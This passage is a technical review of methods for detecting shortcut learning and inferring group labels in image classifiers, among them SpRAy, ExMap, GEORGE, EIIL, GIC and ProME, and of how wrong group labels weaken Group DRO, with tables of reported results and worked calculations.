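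Brain scans show how hard the verdict can be to reach. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 990 scans of Alzheimer's patients and 990 of healthy people. They used LRP, spectral clustering of the maps and several other comparisons to find out what the networks relied on. Many such studies first remove everything outside the brain from the scan, which is called skull-stripping. Accuracy was 81.6% with skull-stripping and 71.1% without. When they also reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes the texture of the brain tissue, accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. Most of the relevance in the heatmaps was at the edge of the brain, where skull-stripping creates a sharp outline.

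Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut, but the outline also reflects brain volume, and doctors use brain shrinkage as a marker of Alzheimer's disease. Whether the feature is spurious therefore depends on what the classifier is for. Group labels wouldn't help much, since skull-stripping affects every scan and leaves no minority group. The obvious remedy is to prepare the images differently.

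### A test against ground-truth labels

Finding a shortcut requires only a few typical images from each cluster, but Group DRO needs a label for every training image. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy's labels against ground-truth labels on five image datasets. The last column of the table gives the WGA of their ERM models on test images, in percent, which measures how heavily each model relied on the spurious attribute. Two figures in a cell are for the symmetric and asymmetric versions described below.

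| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | WGA under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | brightness of a small red square | brightness of the background | 1.8 / 12.0 |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark | 7.3 / 1.0 |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender | 38.2 / 40.6 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue with or without breast cancer | color cast of one of two hospitals | 9.2 / 42.1 |
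| Follicles | maturity of an ovarian follicle | size of the follicle | 48.1 |

For every dataset except Follicles, Delzer and Bender drew two versions of 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the attribute follows the class in 98% of the images of both classes, leaving two minority groups of 10 images each, eight for training and two for validation. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two attribute values and the other is split 98 to 2, leaving one minority group of 10. They used Follicles as it was, with its milder natural imbalance. The classifier was always a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained from random weights.

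The samples are small to imitate medical applications, where data are scarce. This also makes the task harder than the usual benchmarks, since even the Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land.

Delzer and Bender computed attributions with CRP for all training and validation images. They varied the layer, the number of eigenvectors and how they prepared the maps, and they tried four clustering algorithms. They also plotted each embedding with t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that arrange points in a plane so that similar points lie close together. When the algorithms failed, they drew the clusters by hand in ViRelAy, a program for exploring such plots.

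The next table shows the labels they obtained for the small groups. They reported the share of each inferred group that was correct, and the counts are calculated from those shares.

| Version | Small group | True size | Inferred size | Correct images in inferred group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Squares, symmetric | bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
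| Squares, asymmetric | bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | cancer, first hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | cancer, second hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Follicles | immature, large | 125 | 92 | 70 (76%) |
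| Follicles | growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 (63%) |

SpRAy produced no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond or for the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, it worked for only one of the two classes. The other five of the nine datasets have a complete set of labels, but only the labels for the two versions of Squares are close to perfect.

The 30 images assigned to the worst group of CelebA Smiling include six of its ten true members. The other 24 are unsmiling faces with a faint watermark, which belong to the majority. Yet 96.4% of the dataset's group labels are correct. Putting every image in its class's majority group would raise this to 98% but find no minority images.

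The large groups can also be inaccurate. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, half the healthy tissue comes from each hospital. Only 71% and 65% of the images in the two inferred healthy groups belonged there, where guessing would give 50%. The much smaller cancer group from the second hospital was more accurate, at 82%. One possible reason is that the color cast carries more information about the class in some images than in others, so the same color does not always produce the same attribution.

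### Why the labels were poor

Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, even on Squares, where the groups were clearly visible in the plots. Delzer and Bender suspect that the difference in group sizes is to blame, and a simple calculation supports this for k-means, which picks the clusters that minimize the total squared distance from each point to its cluster's center. Suppose 490 majority maps are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and 10 minority maps lie together at a point beyond its end. K-means with two clusters separates the ten only if they are more than about 2 units from the middle of the line. If they are closer, splitting the majority in two reduces the total more. With 250 maps in each group, a distance of 1 unit is enough.

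DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, occasionally gave acceptable results. People using ViRelAy did much better, because they can recognize a small clump next to a large one. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to break the majority group into several pieces. Someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect, however, could mistake each piece for a separate strategy.

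The choice of layer had the strongest effect on label quality. For Squares, layer 6 gave the best results, and the second-to-last layer (layer 12) gave more fragmented ones. This makes sense because brightness is a simple feature that early layers already represent. For the other datasets, the best layers were usually close to the output, but finding them took trial and error. The appearance of the heatmaps did not predict how well they would cluster. On CelebA, clear and interpretable heatmaps often led to poor clusters, while rough ones worked well on Squares. Clustering requires maps that are similar within a group and different between groups.

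How well SpRAy works also depends on the type of attribute. The result for CelebA Smiling surprised Delzer and Bender because the standard demonstration of SpRAy also involved a watermark. In that demonstration, however, the horse photographs either had a watermark or didn't, while every image in CelebA Smiling has one, with an opacity anywhere between 0 and 1 and no natural gap at the dividing line of 0.5. Follicle size has the same problem. Gender is more complex, because the network may use a beard as the cue in one image and makeup or eyebrow shape in another. Images of ten blond men could then produce ten quite different maps, like the two stray points in the example with six maps.

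SpRAy can fail even when the model relies heavily on the attribute. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling, worst-group accuracy was 1%, so the model used the watermark almost exclusively, yet SpRAy gave no usable labels.

Sometimes the clusters were clear but followed a different feature. In Camelyon17, a few images from the first hospital contain a black bar, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the color cast. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped them by background color. Small minority groups make this more likely, because a feature can be absent from them by chance. In the symmetric version of Camelyon17, the first hospital supplies 490 images of healthy tissue and 10 of cancer. If 3% of its images have a black bar, about 15 healthy images will have one, and the chance that none of the 10 cancer images does is $0.97^{10}$, or 74%. In that case, the bar appears only in images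 of healthy tissue, and a network can learn to use it.

Clusters of this kind may reveal a real shortcut, but Delzer and Bender couldn't measure how much harm the black bar or the background color did, because they had no ground-truth labels for either. Finding the bar is useful to someone who wants to know what a model has learned, but not to someone who needs labels for the color cast. The plot alone doesn't show which of these features the clusters follow.

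Delzer and Bender had chosen or created each spurious attribute themselves, so they could tell when a plot separated its values. They doubt that a practitioner without this knowledge would get the same results. Twelve layers, three ways of preparing the maps and five settings for the number of eigenvectors already give 180 embeddings, and a newcomer would have to choose among them without knowing which clusters should appear. The most striking plot could easily be the one with the black bar. Their results are therefore closer to what SpRAy can achieve with a well-informed user than to what a first attempt would give.

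They also argue that projects have little choice, because manual labeling becomes infeasible for large datasets and they know of no other broadly applicable tool. But their own datasets are small enough to label by hand. At five seconds per image, labeling all 1,000 faces by gender takes less than an hour and a half, probably less than it takes to inspect dozens of embeddings. SpRAy could save more labor on a dataset of 100,000 images, where a person still judges only a few clusters. It is also more likely to work there, since a minority group of 1% would have 1,000 members instead of 10.

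SpRAy can also save labor without supplying the final labels. Someone can use the clusters to discover and name the attribute, then label it by one of the less laborious manual methods. Even the poor cluster from CelebA Smiling helps. Six of its 30 images are true minority examples, compared with 10 of the 500 unsmiling faces, so a person checking only the cluster finds them ten times as fast, but misses the other four.

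### Clustering heatmaps without a person

*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) automates the whole procedure. It trains a classifier by ERM, computes LRP heatmaps for the validation images, and clusters the heatmaps of all classes together. Clustering each class separately, as SpRAy users usually do, gave worse results. ExMap then combines each image's cluster with its class to form a pseudo-group, and passes the pseudo-groups to a method that needs group labels, usually DFR.

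Nobody has to interpret the clusters, because DFR only balances them. The number of clusters doesn't have to match the number of true groups. If the algorithm splits waterbirds on water into three clusters, DFR will draw more of those images than it should, but waterbirds on land will still make up a larger share of the sample than of the original data.

According to the supplement to *ExMap*, the heatmaps ranged from 3 to 224 pixels per side. For spectral clustering, Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of clusters using the largest eigengap among the first ten eigenvalues. For k-means, they tried 2 to 15 clusters. They chose DFR's penalty based on accuracy on the worst-performing pseudo-group, but didn't report what score they used to choose the heatmap size or the number of clusters for k-means. This matters to a user without group labels, who would have to make the same choices.

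The table compares DFR's results when its groups come from ExMap and when they come from clustering the network's raw features, as in GEORGE. The figures are WGA in percent, averaged over five runs. C-MNIST is a version of the colored digits in which color follows the class in 99% of the training images. Each UrbanCars column treats only one of the dataset's two spurious attributes as relevant.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | C-MNIST | UrbanCars, background | UrbanCars, object |
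|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 76.8 | 41.1 | 39.6 | 55.6 | 50.8 |
| clusters of features | 91.7 | 83.3 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 76.9 |
| clusters of heatmaps (ExMap) | 92.5 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.4 | 79.2 |
| ground-truth labels | 92.1 | 86.9 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Heatmaps beat features on every dataset, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The standard deviations across runs are below one point, so the advantage is probably real, though small. Chakraborty and colleagues explain the advantage by the difference between attributions and activations.

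The difference is much larger when both of UrbanCars' spurious attributes are present at once. Chakraborty and colleagues found that accuracy on cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object next to them was below the average by 69.0 points with ERM, 63.4 with clusters of features, 30.7 with clusters of heatmaps and 14.2 with ground-truth labels for both attributes. This is the best evidence for heatmaps. With ground-truth labels for the background alone, accuracy on cars with only an unusual object was 29.2 points below the average, about twice the drop under ERM. Clusters of heatmaps avoided this side effect, perhaps because they reflect both attributes.

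Another experiment, which removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images, is harder to interpret. Average accuracy was 78.5% with clusters of heatmaps, 73.2% with clusters of features, 64.7% with ground-truth labels, and 44.2% for ERM, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM classifier was at least 93.7% accurate in every group on plain gray backgrounds. The result seems to depend heavily on how the background is removed or how the network was trained, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the clusters.

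We can also learn little about them from the Waterbirds column. Because the validation set is balanced, LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining reached 92.6% without any groups. The same weakness affects two of ExMap's ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method at a time. In the first, replacing spectral clustering with k-means changed WGA from 92.6% to 92.5%, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. But they ran this comparison only on Waterbirds, where retraining without clusters does about as well. In the second, also on Waterbirds, they used the pseudo-groups with JTT, which reached 86.9%, compared with 86.7% using ground-truth validation labels.

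CelebA is a better test. LaBonte and colleagues reached 73.7% on it with class-balanced retraining, about 11 points below ExMap, so the clusters do seem to contain information about gender. This is surprising, because Delzer and Bender found no usable gender labels in CelebA even by hand. However, the two studies measured different things. Chakraborty and colleagues reported the accuracy of the final classifier, not of the inferred labels, and a rough grouping may be enough to make a balanced set less biased.

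ExMap also had far more minority images, with 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set compared with 10 in each of Delzer and Bender's samples. Its network had already been pretrained on ImageNet. ExMap's results on C-MNIST suggest that the number of minority images matters more than their share. The two minority groups there make up only about 1% of their classes in the validation set, less than the 2% in Delzer and Bender's samples, but they contain 45 and 49 images. ExMap still came within two points of the result from ground-truth labels, although color is also a very simple spurious attribute.

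## Inferring groups from features, errors and comparison data

ExMap obtains its groups by clustering heatmaps. Other methods cluster the network's features, use its mistakes, or compare the training data with a second dataset. None of them needs a person to name the spurious attribute, so they mainly require computing time.

Researchers usually judge these methods by the final classifier's accuracy, which also depends on the training method. Precision and recall measure how well the inferred groups match the true ones. *Precision* is the share of an inferred group's members that belong to the true group, and *recall* is the share of the true group's members that the inferred group contains. An algorithm that labeled every blond person in CelebA's training set as a man would have 100% recall and 5.7% precision for blond men.

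### Clustering features

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced GEORGE for classes that contain unlabeled subclasses. (Sohoni later led the work on BARACK as well.) They cite a chest X-ray model that recognized collapsed lungs much less reliably in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the common treatment, so the images without one are the ones that matter for diagnosis. GEORGE works as follows:

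1. Train a network by ERM and record the activations of its second-to-last layer for every image.
2. Reduce these activations to a few dimensions with UMAP.
3. Cluster each class separately, choosing the number of clusters by the silhouette score. For one image, this score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its mean distance to its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the nearest other cluster.
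4. Cluster again with a larger number of clusters, keep the small ones that step 3 missed, and filter out those that look spurious.
5. Run Group DRO with the clusters as groups, and select a checkpoint by its accuracy on the worst cluster of validation images.

Sohoni and colleagues added step 4 because k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Delzer and Bender had the same problem with automatic clustering in SpRAy.

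GEORGE assumes that the groups are separated in the network's feature space. Sohoni and colleagues argue that the last layer's prediction depends only on the features, so if two groups had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features differ, and a larger gap implies a larger difference. But two groups can differ without forming separate clusters. If the minority images lie at the edge of a large cloud of majority images, a clustering algorithm will draw its boundary through the cloud and put many majority images in the same cluster as the minority ones.

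They also proved that GEORGE's excess worst-group loss can shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples, the same rate as with true group labels. The proof assumes that each group follows its own Gaussian distribution in a feature space that the algorithm can access. The proof also uses each example's probability of belonging to each group, while the procedure above assigns each example to a single cluster.

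The next table shows how well the clusters matched the true groups on the training data. It gives the share of runs in which at least one cluster exceeded both the precision and the recall shown. U-MNIST contains handwritten digits sorted into 0–4 and 5–9, with 95% of the eights removed. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the benign ones include a colored patch that makes them easy to classify.

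| Group | Share of its class | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 5% | 100% | 19% | 91% |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 5% | 100% | 33% | 93% |
| CelebA: blond men | 6% | 100% | 14% | 88% |
| CelebA: blond men, pretrained features | 6% | 100% | 93% | 68% |
| U-MNIST: eights | 1.2% | 80% | 54% | 74% |
| ISIC: benign, no patch | 48% | 100% | 99% | 59% |
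| ISIC: benign, needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 77% | 92% |

Recall is high for the small groups, but precision is often low. The cluster for blond men has 88% recall and 14% precision, so it contains about 1,200 men and 7,500 women. The proportion of men in the cluster is only about two and a half times that in the blond class as a whole.

Replacing the network's features with those of BiT, an image model pretrained on a very large dataset, raised precision to 93%. The cluster would then contain about 940 men and 70 women. A network trained only to recognize blond hair may represent gender less clearly than a general-purpose one. On the other three datasets, however, GEORGE gave better final results with the ERM network's features. Sohoni and colleagues left open how to choose between the two automatically, so a user without group labels has to guess.

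Imprecise clusters also make a classifier look better than it is. On CelebA, the ERM model's accuracy was 40.3% on blond men but 56.7% on the worst cluster. Clustering BiT features instead gave an estimate of 33.9%. Both estimates are far closer to the true 40.3% than the overall accuracy of 95.7% is, so clustering can reveal a problem even when the clusters are too impure to identify individual minority images.

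GEORGE also found unexpected groups. In 70% of the ISIC runs, it split the benign images without a patch into several clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the others. Sohoni and colleagues could explain this split because the dataset recorded which lesions had needed a biopsy. They also point out that a classifier may do badly on a group because the group is inherently hard, meaning that its examples resemble those of another class. Group labels can correct for a group's small size but can't make an inherently hard group easier.

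### Why mistakes reveal minority examples

A classifier that used only the background to recognize birds would misclassify exactly the minority groups. Real classifiers are less consistent. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which the spurious attribute matches the class, and let $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\text{maj}}$ be the classifier's error rates on minority and majority examples. The recall of the error set is then $e_{\min}$, and its precision is

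$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,e_{\min}}{(1-\rho)\,e_{\min} + \rho\,e_{\text{maj}}}.$$

The formula of Garg and colleagues is the special case in which the classifier departs from the spurious attribute with the same probability $\epsilon$ in every group, so that $e_{\min} = 1-\epsilon$ and $e_{\text{maj}} = \epsilon$. With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up 72% of the errors, but the share can be much lower. For example, with 1,000 examples, $\rho = 0.98$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the classifier misclassifies 18 of the 20 minority examples and 98 of the 980 majority examples, so only 16% of its errors are minority examples.

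In this special case, minority examples make up more than half of the errors only if $\epsilon < 1-\rho$. With a 98% correlation, the classifier's predictions must differ from the spurious attribute in fewer than 2% of cases. A stronger correlation leaves fewer minority examples, so even a small error rate on the majority produces enough errors to outnumber them.

A classifier that has learned part of the intended feature also gets more minority examples right, so its errors include fewer of them and recall falls. At the group error rates of Sagawa and colleagues' ERM classifier, 4,795 new Waterbirds images with the same group proportions as the training set would produce about 128 errors. These would include only 61 of the 240 minority images, a recall of 25% at a precision of 48%. Group inference therefore works best with a classifier that relies on the spurious attribute more than a well-trained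 one does.

JTT stops training its first model early because a network that has memorized its training images makes no mistakes on them. XRM, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains twin networks on disjoint halves of the training data. As Garg and colleagues describe it, each network classifies the half it did not see, and XRM infers the groups from their confident mistakes. Memorizing one half does not prevent mistakes on the other, and XRM needs no group labels, even on the validation set. But each network trains on only half of the minority examples, which in Waterbirds means about 28 waterbirds on land.

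### EIIL

Creager and colleagues' EIIL searches for the division of the data under which a given classifier looks least invariant. Let $f(x_i)$ be the classifier's output for example $i$, with its sign indicating the predicted class, and let $q_i(e)$ be the degree to which the example belongs to environment $e$. With two environments, the objective can be written as

$$\max_q \sum_{e} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(\alpha f(x_i), y_i\big) \Big|_{\alpha=1} \right)^2 .$$

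The factor $\alpha$ scales the classifier's confidence. In an environment where the background always matches the bird, a classifier that relies on the background would reduce its loss by being more confident, so the derivative is negative. Where the background never matches, being less confident would reduce its loss, so the derivative is positive.

For two classes and the log loss, the division that maximizes the objective puts all the correctly classified examples in one environment and all the misclassified ones in the other. Correctly classified examples contribute negative terms to the derivative and misclassified ones contribute positive terms, so mixing them in one environment makes the terms cancel. In this setting, EIIL amounts to using the classifier's mistakes, and it depends on the same assumption as JTT. This explains why it failed on colored digits when shape was the better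 predictor, since the classifier then misclassified the images with an unusual shape.

### Neural classification trees

The neural classification tree of Garg and colleagues also uses mistakes to form easy and hard branches, but it keeps these branches as part of the classifier. Training continues with the branches as classes, and they can split again, for up to three rounds in total.

To classify a new image, the network computes a score for every final branch, or leaf, and picks the leaf with the highest score. That leaf gives the predicted class and indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples of that class. Group DRO and JTT do not indicate which examples a new image resembles.

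Garg and colleagues report *capture rates*, the share of each true group that ends up in a given leaf. For a minority group and its hard leaf, this is the recall. They don't report precision, so the last column is an estimate, which assumes that every majority image missing from a class's easy leaf went to the hard leaf of the same class. The estimate uses the proportions of the training data and compares only images of the same class. The true precision could be higher, because some of the missing images may have gone to another class. "Colored digits" refers to a five-class version in which each class has its usual color in 99.5% of the training images.

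| Minority group | Captured by the hard leaf | Majority images kept by the easy leaf | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 82.2% | 92.3% | 36% |
| Waterbirds on land | 74.4% | 89.5% | 27% |
| Blond men | 73.3% | 74.2% | 15% |
| Eights in U-MNIST | 71.4% | 86.4% | 6% |
| Digits in an unusual color | 83.7% | 98.7% | 24% |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 47.3% | 99.7% | 99% |

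The captured shares are lower than the 98% that the theory predicts for $\epsilon = 0.02$. The two columns of rates also don't fit a single $\epsilon$. For landbirds, a capture rate of 82.2% would imply an $\epsilon$ of about 18%, but at most 7.7% of the majority images left the easy leaf. The network seems to depart from the background mostly when the bird's features conflict with it.

The lesions without a patch are the easiest to separate cleanly because they make up about half of the benign class. For the eights, even a modest error rate on the other digits fills the hard leaf with majority images. Garg and colleagues note that a small misrouting rate can let a very large easy group outnumber the true minority in the hard branch. They also merge any hard branch that has fewer training images than a set minimum into its easy sibling. This stabilizes training but, depending on the minimum,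 could remove a minority group of ten images.

### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou's method, GIC, tries to separate the spurious attribute from the intended feature by looking for a correlation that changes between datasets. It trains a small classifier on a network's features to output a guess $\hat a$ at the spurious attribute. Its objective is

$$\max \; I(y;\hat a) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{c}}(y \mid \hat a)\big).$$

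The mutual information $I(y;\hat a)$ is high if the guess predicts the class in the training data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the relation between guess and class differs between the training data and the comparison data. The weight $\gamma$ was 10 in the image experiments. In practice, Han and Zou replace the mutual information with the ordinary classification loss, which is easier to compute. Each image's group is the combination of its guess and its class.

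With $\gamma = 0$, the small classifier learns only to predict the class. The inferred minority groups then contain the images it gets wrong, so GIC becomes another error-based method. The KL term pushes the classifier toward a feature whose link to the class is unstable, and the strength of that push depends on how much the training and comparison data differ. Han and Zou used the validation sets for comparison. If $\hat a$ were the true background, the KL term on Waterbirds would be about 0.54 bits, because the validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The CelebA validation set is almost as unbalanced as the training set, so the term would be only about 0.0002 bits if $\hat a$ were the true gender.

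Despite this, GIC's recall for the minority groups was above 80% on CelebA. It was also above 80% on the red and green digits of CMNIST and on CivilComments, and above 60% on Waterbirds. Its precision was higher than that of ERM and EIIL on almost every dataset. The comparison data probably contributed little to the CelebA result. Han and Zou suggest that when the two datasets match, the second term may favor either feature, and the spurious one wins out because the network tends to learn it first. They observed more variation between runs in this case.

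GIC can also work without class labels in the comparison data by comparing the images' features instead of their classes, which gives a lower bound on the original KL term. In the CMNIST experiments, 3,000 to 10,000 unlabeled images were more useful than 10 to 1,000 labeled ones. However, the proof assumes that images from the same group look alike in both datasets. If the comparison images came from a different camera, the features would differ for a reason unrelated to the spurious correlation.

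Once the features were available, training the small classifier and labeling the images took only one minute for Waterbirds and just under nine minutes for CelebA on a single graphics card. Obtaining suitable comparison data will probably take more resources than this computation.

GIC's mistakes indicate what it had learned. On CelebA, 91.7% of the images with a wrong gender label showed women with short hair, whom GIC labeled as men. The other 8.3% showed men with long hair. On Waterbirds, it often labeled water as land if the scene contained many trees or branches. Han and Zou call this semantic consistency, since images that look alike receive the same label. The classifier may respond to something close to hair length, in which case some of these errors are reasonable. But they fill the inferred group of blond men with blond women, so methods that give this group more weight again emphasize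 part of the majority.

### ProME and the cost of a median split

A method from 2026 avoids deciding which examples are errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, rank the training images by how well they fit their class and divide them at the median:

1. Train the network briefly by ERM, with a classifier that compares an image's features $\phi(x)$ with the average features $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ of the two classes, called prototypes.
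2. Compute each image's margin, $s = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y})$, where $y$ is its true class.
3. Put the images with margins up to the median in one environment and the rest in another.
4. Continue training with penalties that encourage the same classifier to work equally well in both environments.
5. Retrain the last layer of several saved checkpoints on validation images with group labels, as in DFR, and keep the best result.

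An image has a low margin if it resembles the other class more than its own. Like the error-based methods, Wang and colleagues' method assumes that the network learns the spurious attribute first, so that minority images get low margins. They prove that under ideal separation, the lower-margin half of the training set contains every minority image. Minority images then make up twice as large a share of that half as of the whole training set, which is the maximum possible. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images belong to minority groups, precision therefore can't exceed 10%.

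Wang and colleagues report a higher figure for test images, where minority images made up 68% of the lower environment and 1% of the upper one. But half the Waterbirds test images belong to minority groups. On the training data, they report a balanced accuracy of 74%, which is the average of the split's accuracy on minority images and its accuracy on majority images. For a median split, this implies a recall of about 96% and a precision of just under 10%.

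Such a split would be a poor substitute for group labels in Group DRO, but ProME needs only two environments in which the correlation differs. At these rates, the background matches the bird in about 90% of the lower half and 99.5% of the upper half. It is less clear whether that difference helps, because removing the penalties left final worst-group accuracy at 90.7%, compared with 90.3% when Wang and colleagues kept them. The result seems to depend mostly on the group-labeled validation images in step 5.

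The margin also gives the same information as the loss. For ProME's classifier, the log loss on an image is $\log(1 + e^{-s/\tau})$, where $s$ is the margin and $\tau$ is a fixed constant. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so ranking images by lowest margin or by highest loss gives the same order. In the experiments, splitting the images by loss worked about as well as splitting them by margin.

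### Does SpRAy have an alternative?

GEORGE, EIIL, XRM and GIC divide the training examples into groups without manual labeling, and all four appeared before Delzer and Bender's 2026 study. Delzer and Bender nevertheless write that, to their knowledge, manual annotation is the only broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for obtaining group labels, though their introduction also describes JTT.

The claim is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "broadly suitable". GEORGE's clusters can be very impure, error-based methods need a classifier that follows the spurious attribute closely, and GIC needs comparison data in which the correlation differs from that in the training data. Delzer and Bender kept the correlation equally strong in their training and validation data, so GIC's second term would have had almost no difference to detect. But SpRAy isn't broadly suitable by this standard either,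 since it produced no usable labels for three of their nine datasets.

A better argument for SpRAy is that some corrections require labels for one particular feature. Delzer and Bender also tested Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that estimates the direction in feature space along which the spurious attribute varies. One way to estimate it is to compute the covariance between the network's activations and the attribute labels within a class. If the labels come from the classifier's errors, and many of the images labeled as minority are actually majority images that are blurred or oddly posed, the estimated direction will partly represent blur and pose. Suppressing it could remove useful information and leave some of the spurious attribute in place.

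SpRAy's clusters can be impure too, but a person looks at them and decides what they represent before using them. The other methods output an unnamed cluster or hard branch, though a person can inspect these as well. Garg and colleagues drew heatmaps for randomly chosen images from each leaf of their tree. For waterbirds, the heatmaps highlighted mainly the water in the easy leaf and the bird in the hard one. For blond people, they highlighted the lower part of the face in the easy leaf and the hair in the hard one. Someone who compared the two leaves could probably identify the shortcut, although the grouping itself didn't use heatmaps.

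The small groups in Delzer and Bender's experiments remain the main uncertainty. GIC's smallest training group had 56 images, as did GEORGE's in the Waterbirds experiment. The closest case is the five-class set of colored digits, whose 20 minority groups average about 13 training images. The trees captured 83.7% of these images. Garg and colleagues list earlier results on the same dataset, with worst-group accuracies of 76.4% for GEORGE and 72.8% for EIIL.

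This is encouraging, but the setting differs from one with ten minority images in a dataset of 1,000. Each class has four unusual colors, so its hard leaf can pool about 50 images that break the usual pattern. The training set has 54,000 images, which makes both digits and colors easy to learn. The validation set has another 6,000, with no correlation between color and class, whereas Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each minority group.

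Their results suggest that errors might have worked better than SpRAy on some of their data. In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 7.3%, so a classifier applied to images it had not trained on would misclassify about nine of the ten images in the worst group. SpRAy's cluster for that group contained only six of the ten, along with 24 images from other groups. The classifier's errors would include fewer images from other groups if it misclassified fewer than 24 (4.9%) of the 490 unsmiling faces with a faint watermark.

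The asymmetric version looks even more promising, because worst-group accuracy there was 1% and SpRAy found nothing usable. On CelebA Blond, however, ERM classified about 40% of the worst group correctly, so its errors would miss those images. Delzer and Bender compared only ground-truth labels with those from SpRAy, so labels inferred from errors would still need to be tested, preferably using XRM's twin networks, each of which would train on about four images from each small group.

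## What wrong group labels do to Group DRO

Group DRO can change how much weight each group gets, but the labels determine which examples each group contains. Delzer and Bender trained Group DRO once with ground-truth labels and once with labels from SpRAy. The SpRAy labels for the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling contain enough errors that simple arithmetic can show how wrong labels affect Group DRO.

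### How a diluted group loses weight

SpRAy's group of 30 unsmiling faces with a bold watermark contains six true members and 24 faces with a faint watermark. The four true members that SpRAy missed are in the inferred group of 470 faces with a faint one. Suppose a classifier relies on the watermark, so that its loss is 2.0 on every image whose watermark breaks the usual pattern and 0.1 on all others. With true labels, the unsmiling faces with a bold watermark have an average loss of 2.0. With SpRAy's labels, the average is

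$$\frac{6 \times 2.0 + 24 \times 0.1}{30} = 0.48.$$

The table shows the effect on the weights after one round of Group DRO, starting from 0.25 for each group and using a step size of 1.

| Group | Loss, true labels | Weight, true labels | Loss, SpRAy labels | Weight, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not smiling, bold watermark | 2.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| smiling, faint watermark | 2.00 | 0.43 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
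| not smiling, faint watermark | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| smiling, bold watermark | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With SpRAy's labels, the first group's weight falls below its starting value, because the other minority group has fewer false members and therefore a higher loss. The first group's weight is also spread over 30 images instead of 10. Its ten true members together get 43% of the total weight with true labels, but less than 5% with SpRAy's labels. The 24 false members get 18%, and because the watermark matches the class in all of them, the extra weight reinforces the shortcut.

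The size adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ becomes less useful too. It is $\sqrt{3}$ times smaller for a group of 30 than for a group of 10. (These counts include validation images. About four fifths of the images are for training, which leaves the proportions much the same.)

### False members, missed members and the wrong feature

When a group includes examples that don't belong to it, its average loss can understate the loss of its true members. If a share $p$ of an inferred group belongs there, the true members' average loss can be up to $1/p$ times the group's average. At $p = 0.2$, the group can have a loss of 0.1, which looks like a good fit, while its true members have a loss close to 0.5. Even a low rate of random errors mostly adds false members to the minority group, as with CelebA's gender labels, because the majority group has many more images to mislabel.

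Missed members have almost no influence in the large group they end up in. A loss of 2.0 on each of the four missed faces adds only 0.017 to the average loss over that group's 470 images. This may do little harm if the four resemble the six faces that SpRAy found, since the classifier can learn from those six. But SpRAy sorts images by how the model uses them, so the missed faces may differ systematically from the ones it found. In that case, Group DRO would put extra weight on only one kind of minority image.

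A partition can also follow the wrong feature, as when SpRAy grouped tissue images by a black bar instead of their color cast. If the bar were unrelated to the color cast, both groups within a class would contain the same mix of colors, and reweighting the groups wouldn't change the link between color and class. If the groups followed the intended feature, Group DRO would push the classifier toward the spurious one, as in the earlier example with two features. Correcting individual labels wouldn't help in either case, since every image may already be labeled correctly for the feature that the groups follow.

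### Results with true labels and SpRAy labels

Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks already trained with ERM, so that every correction method started from the same biased model. Group DRO could update all layers, and a weight decay of 0.1 generally worked best. They measured AGA on the validation set after every epoch (one pass over the training data) and kept the best version, which usually appeared after several hundred epochs.

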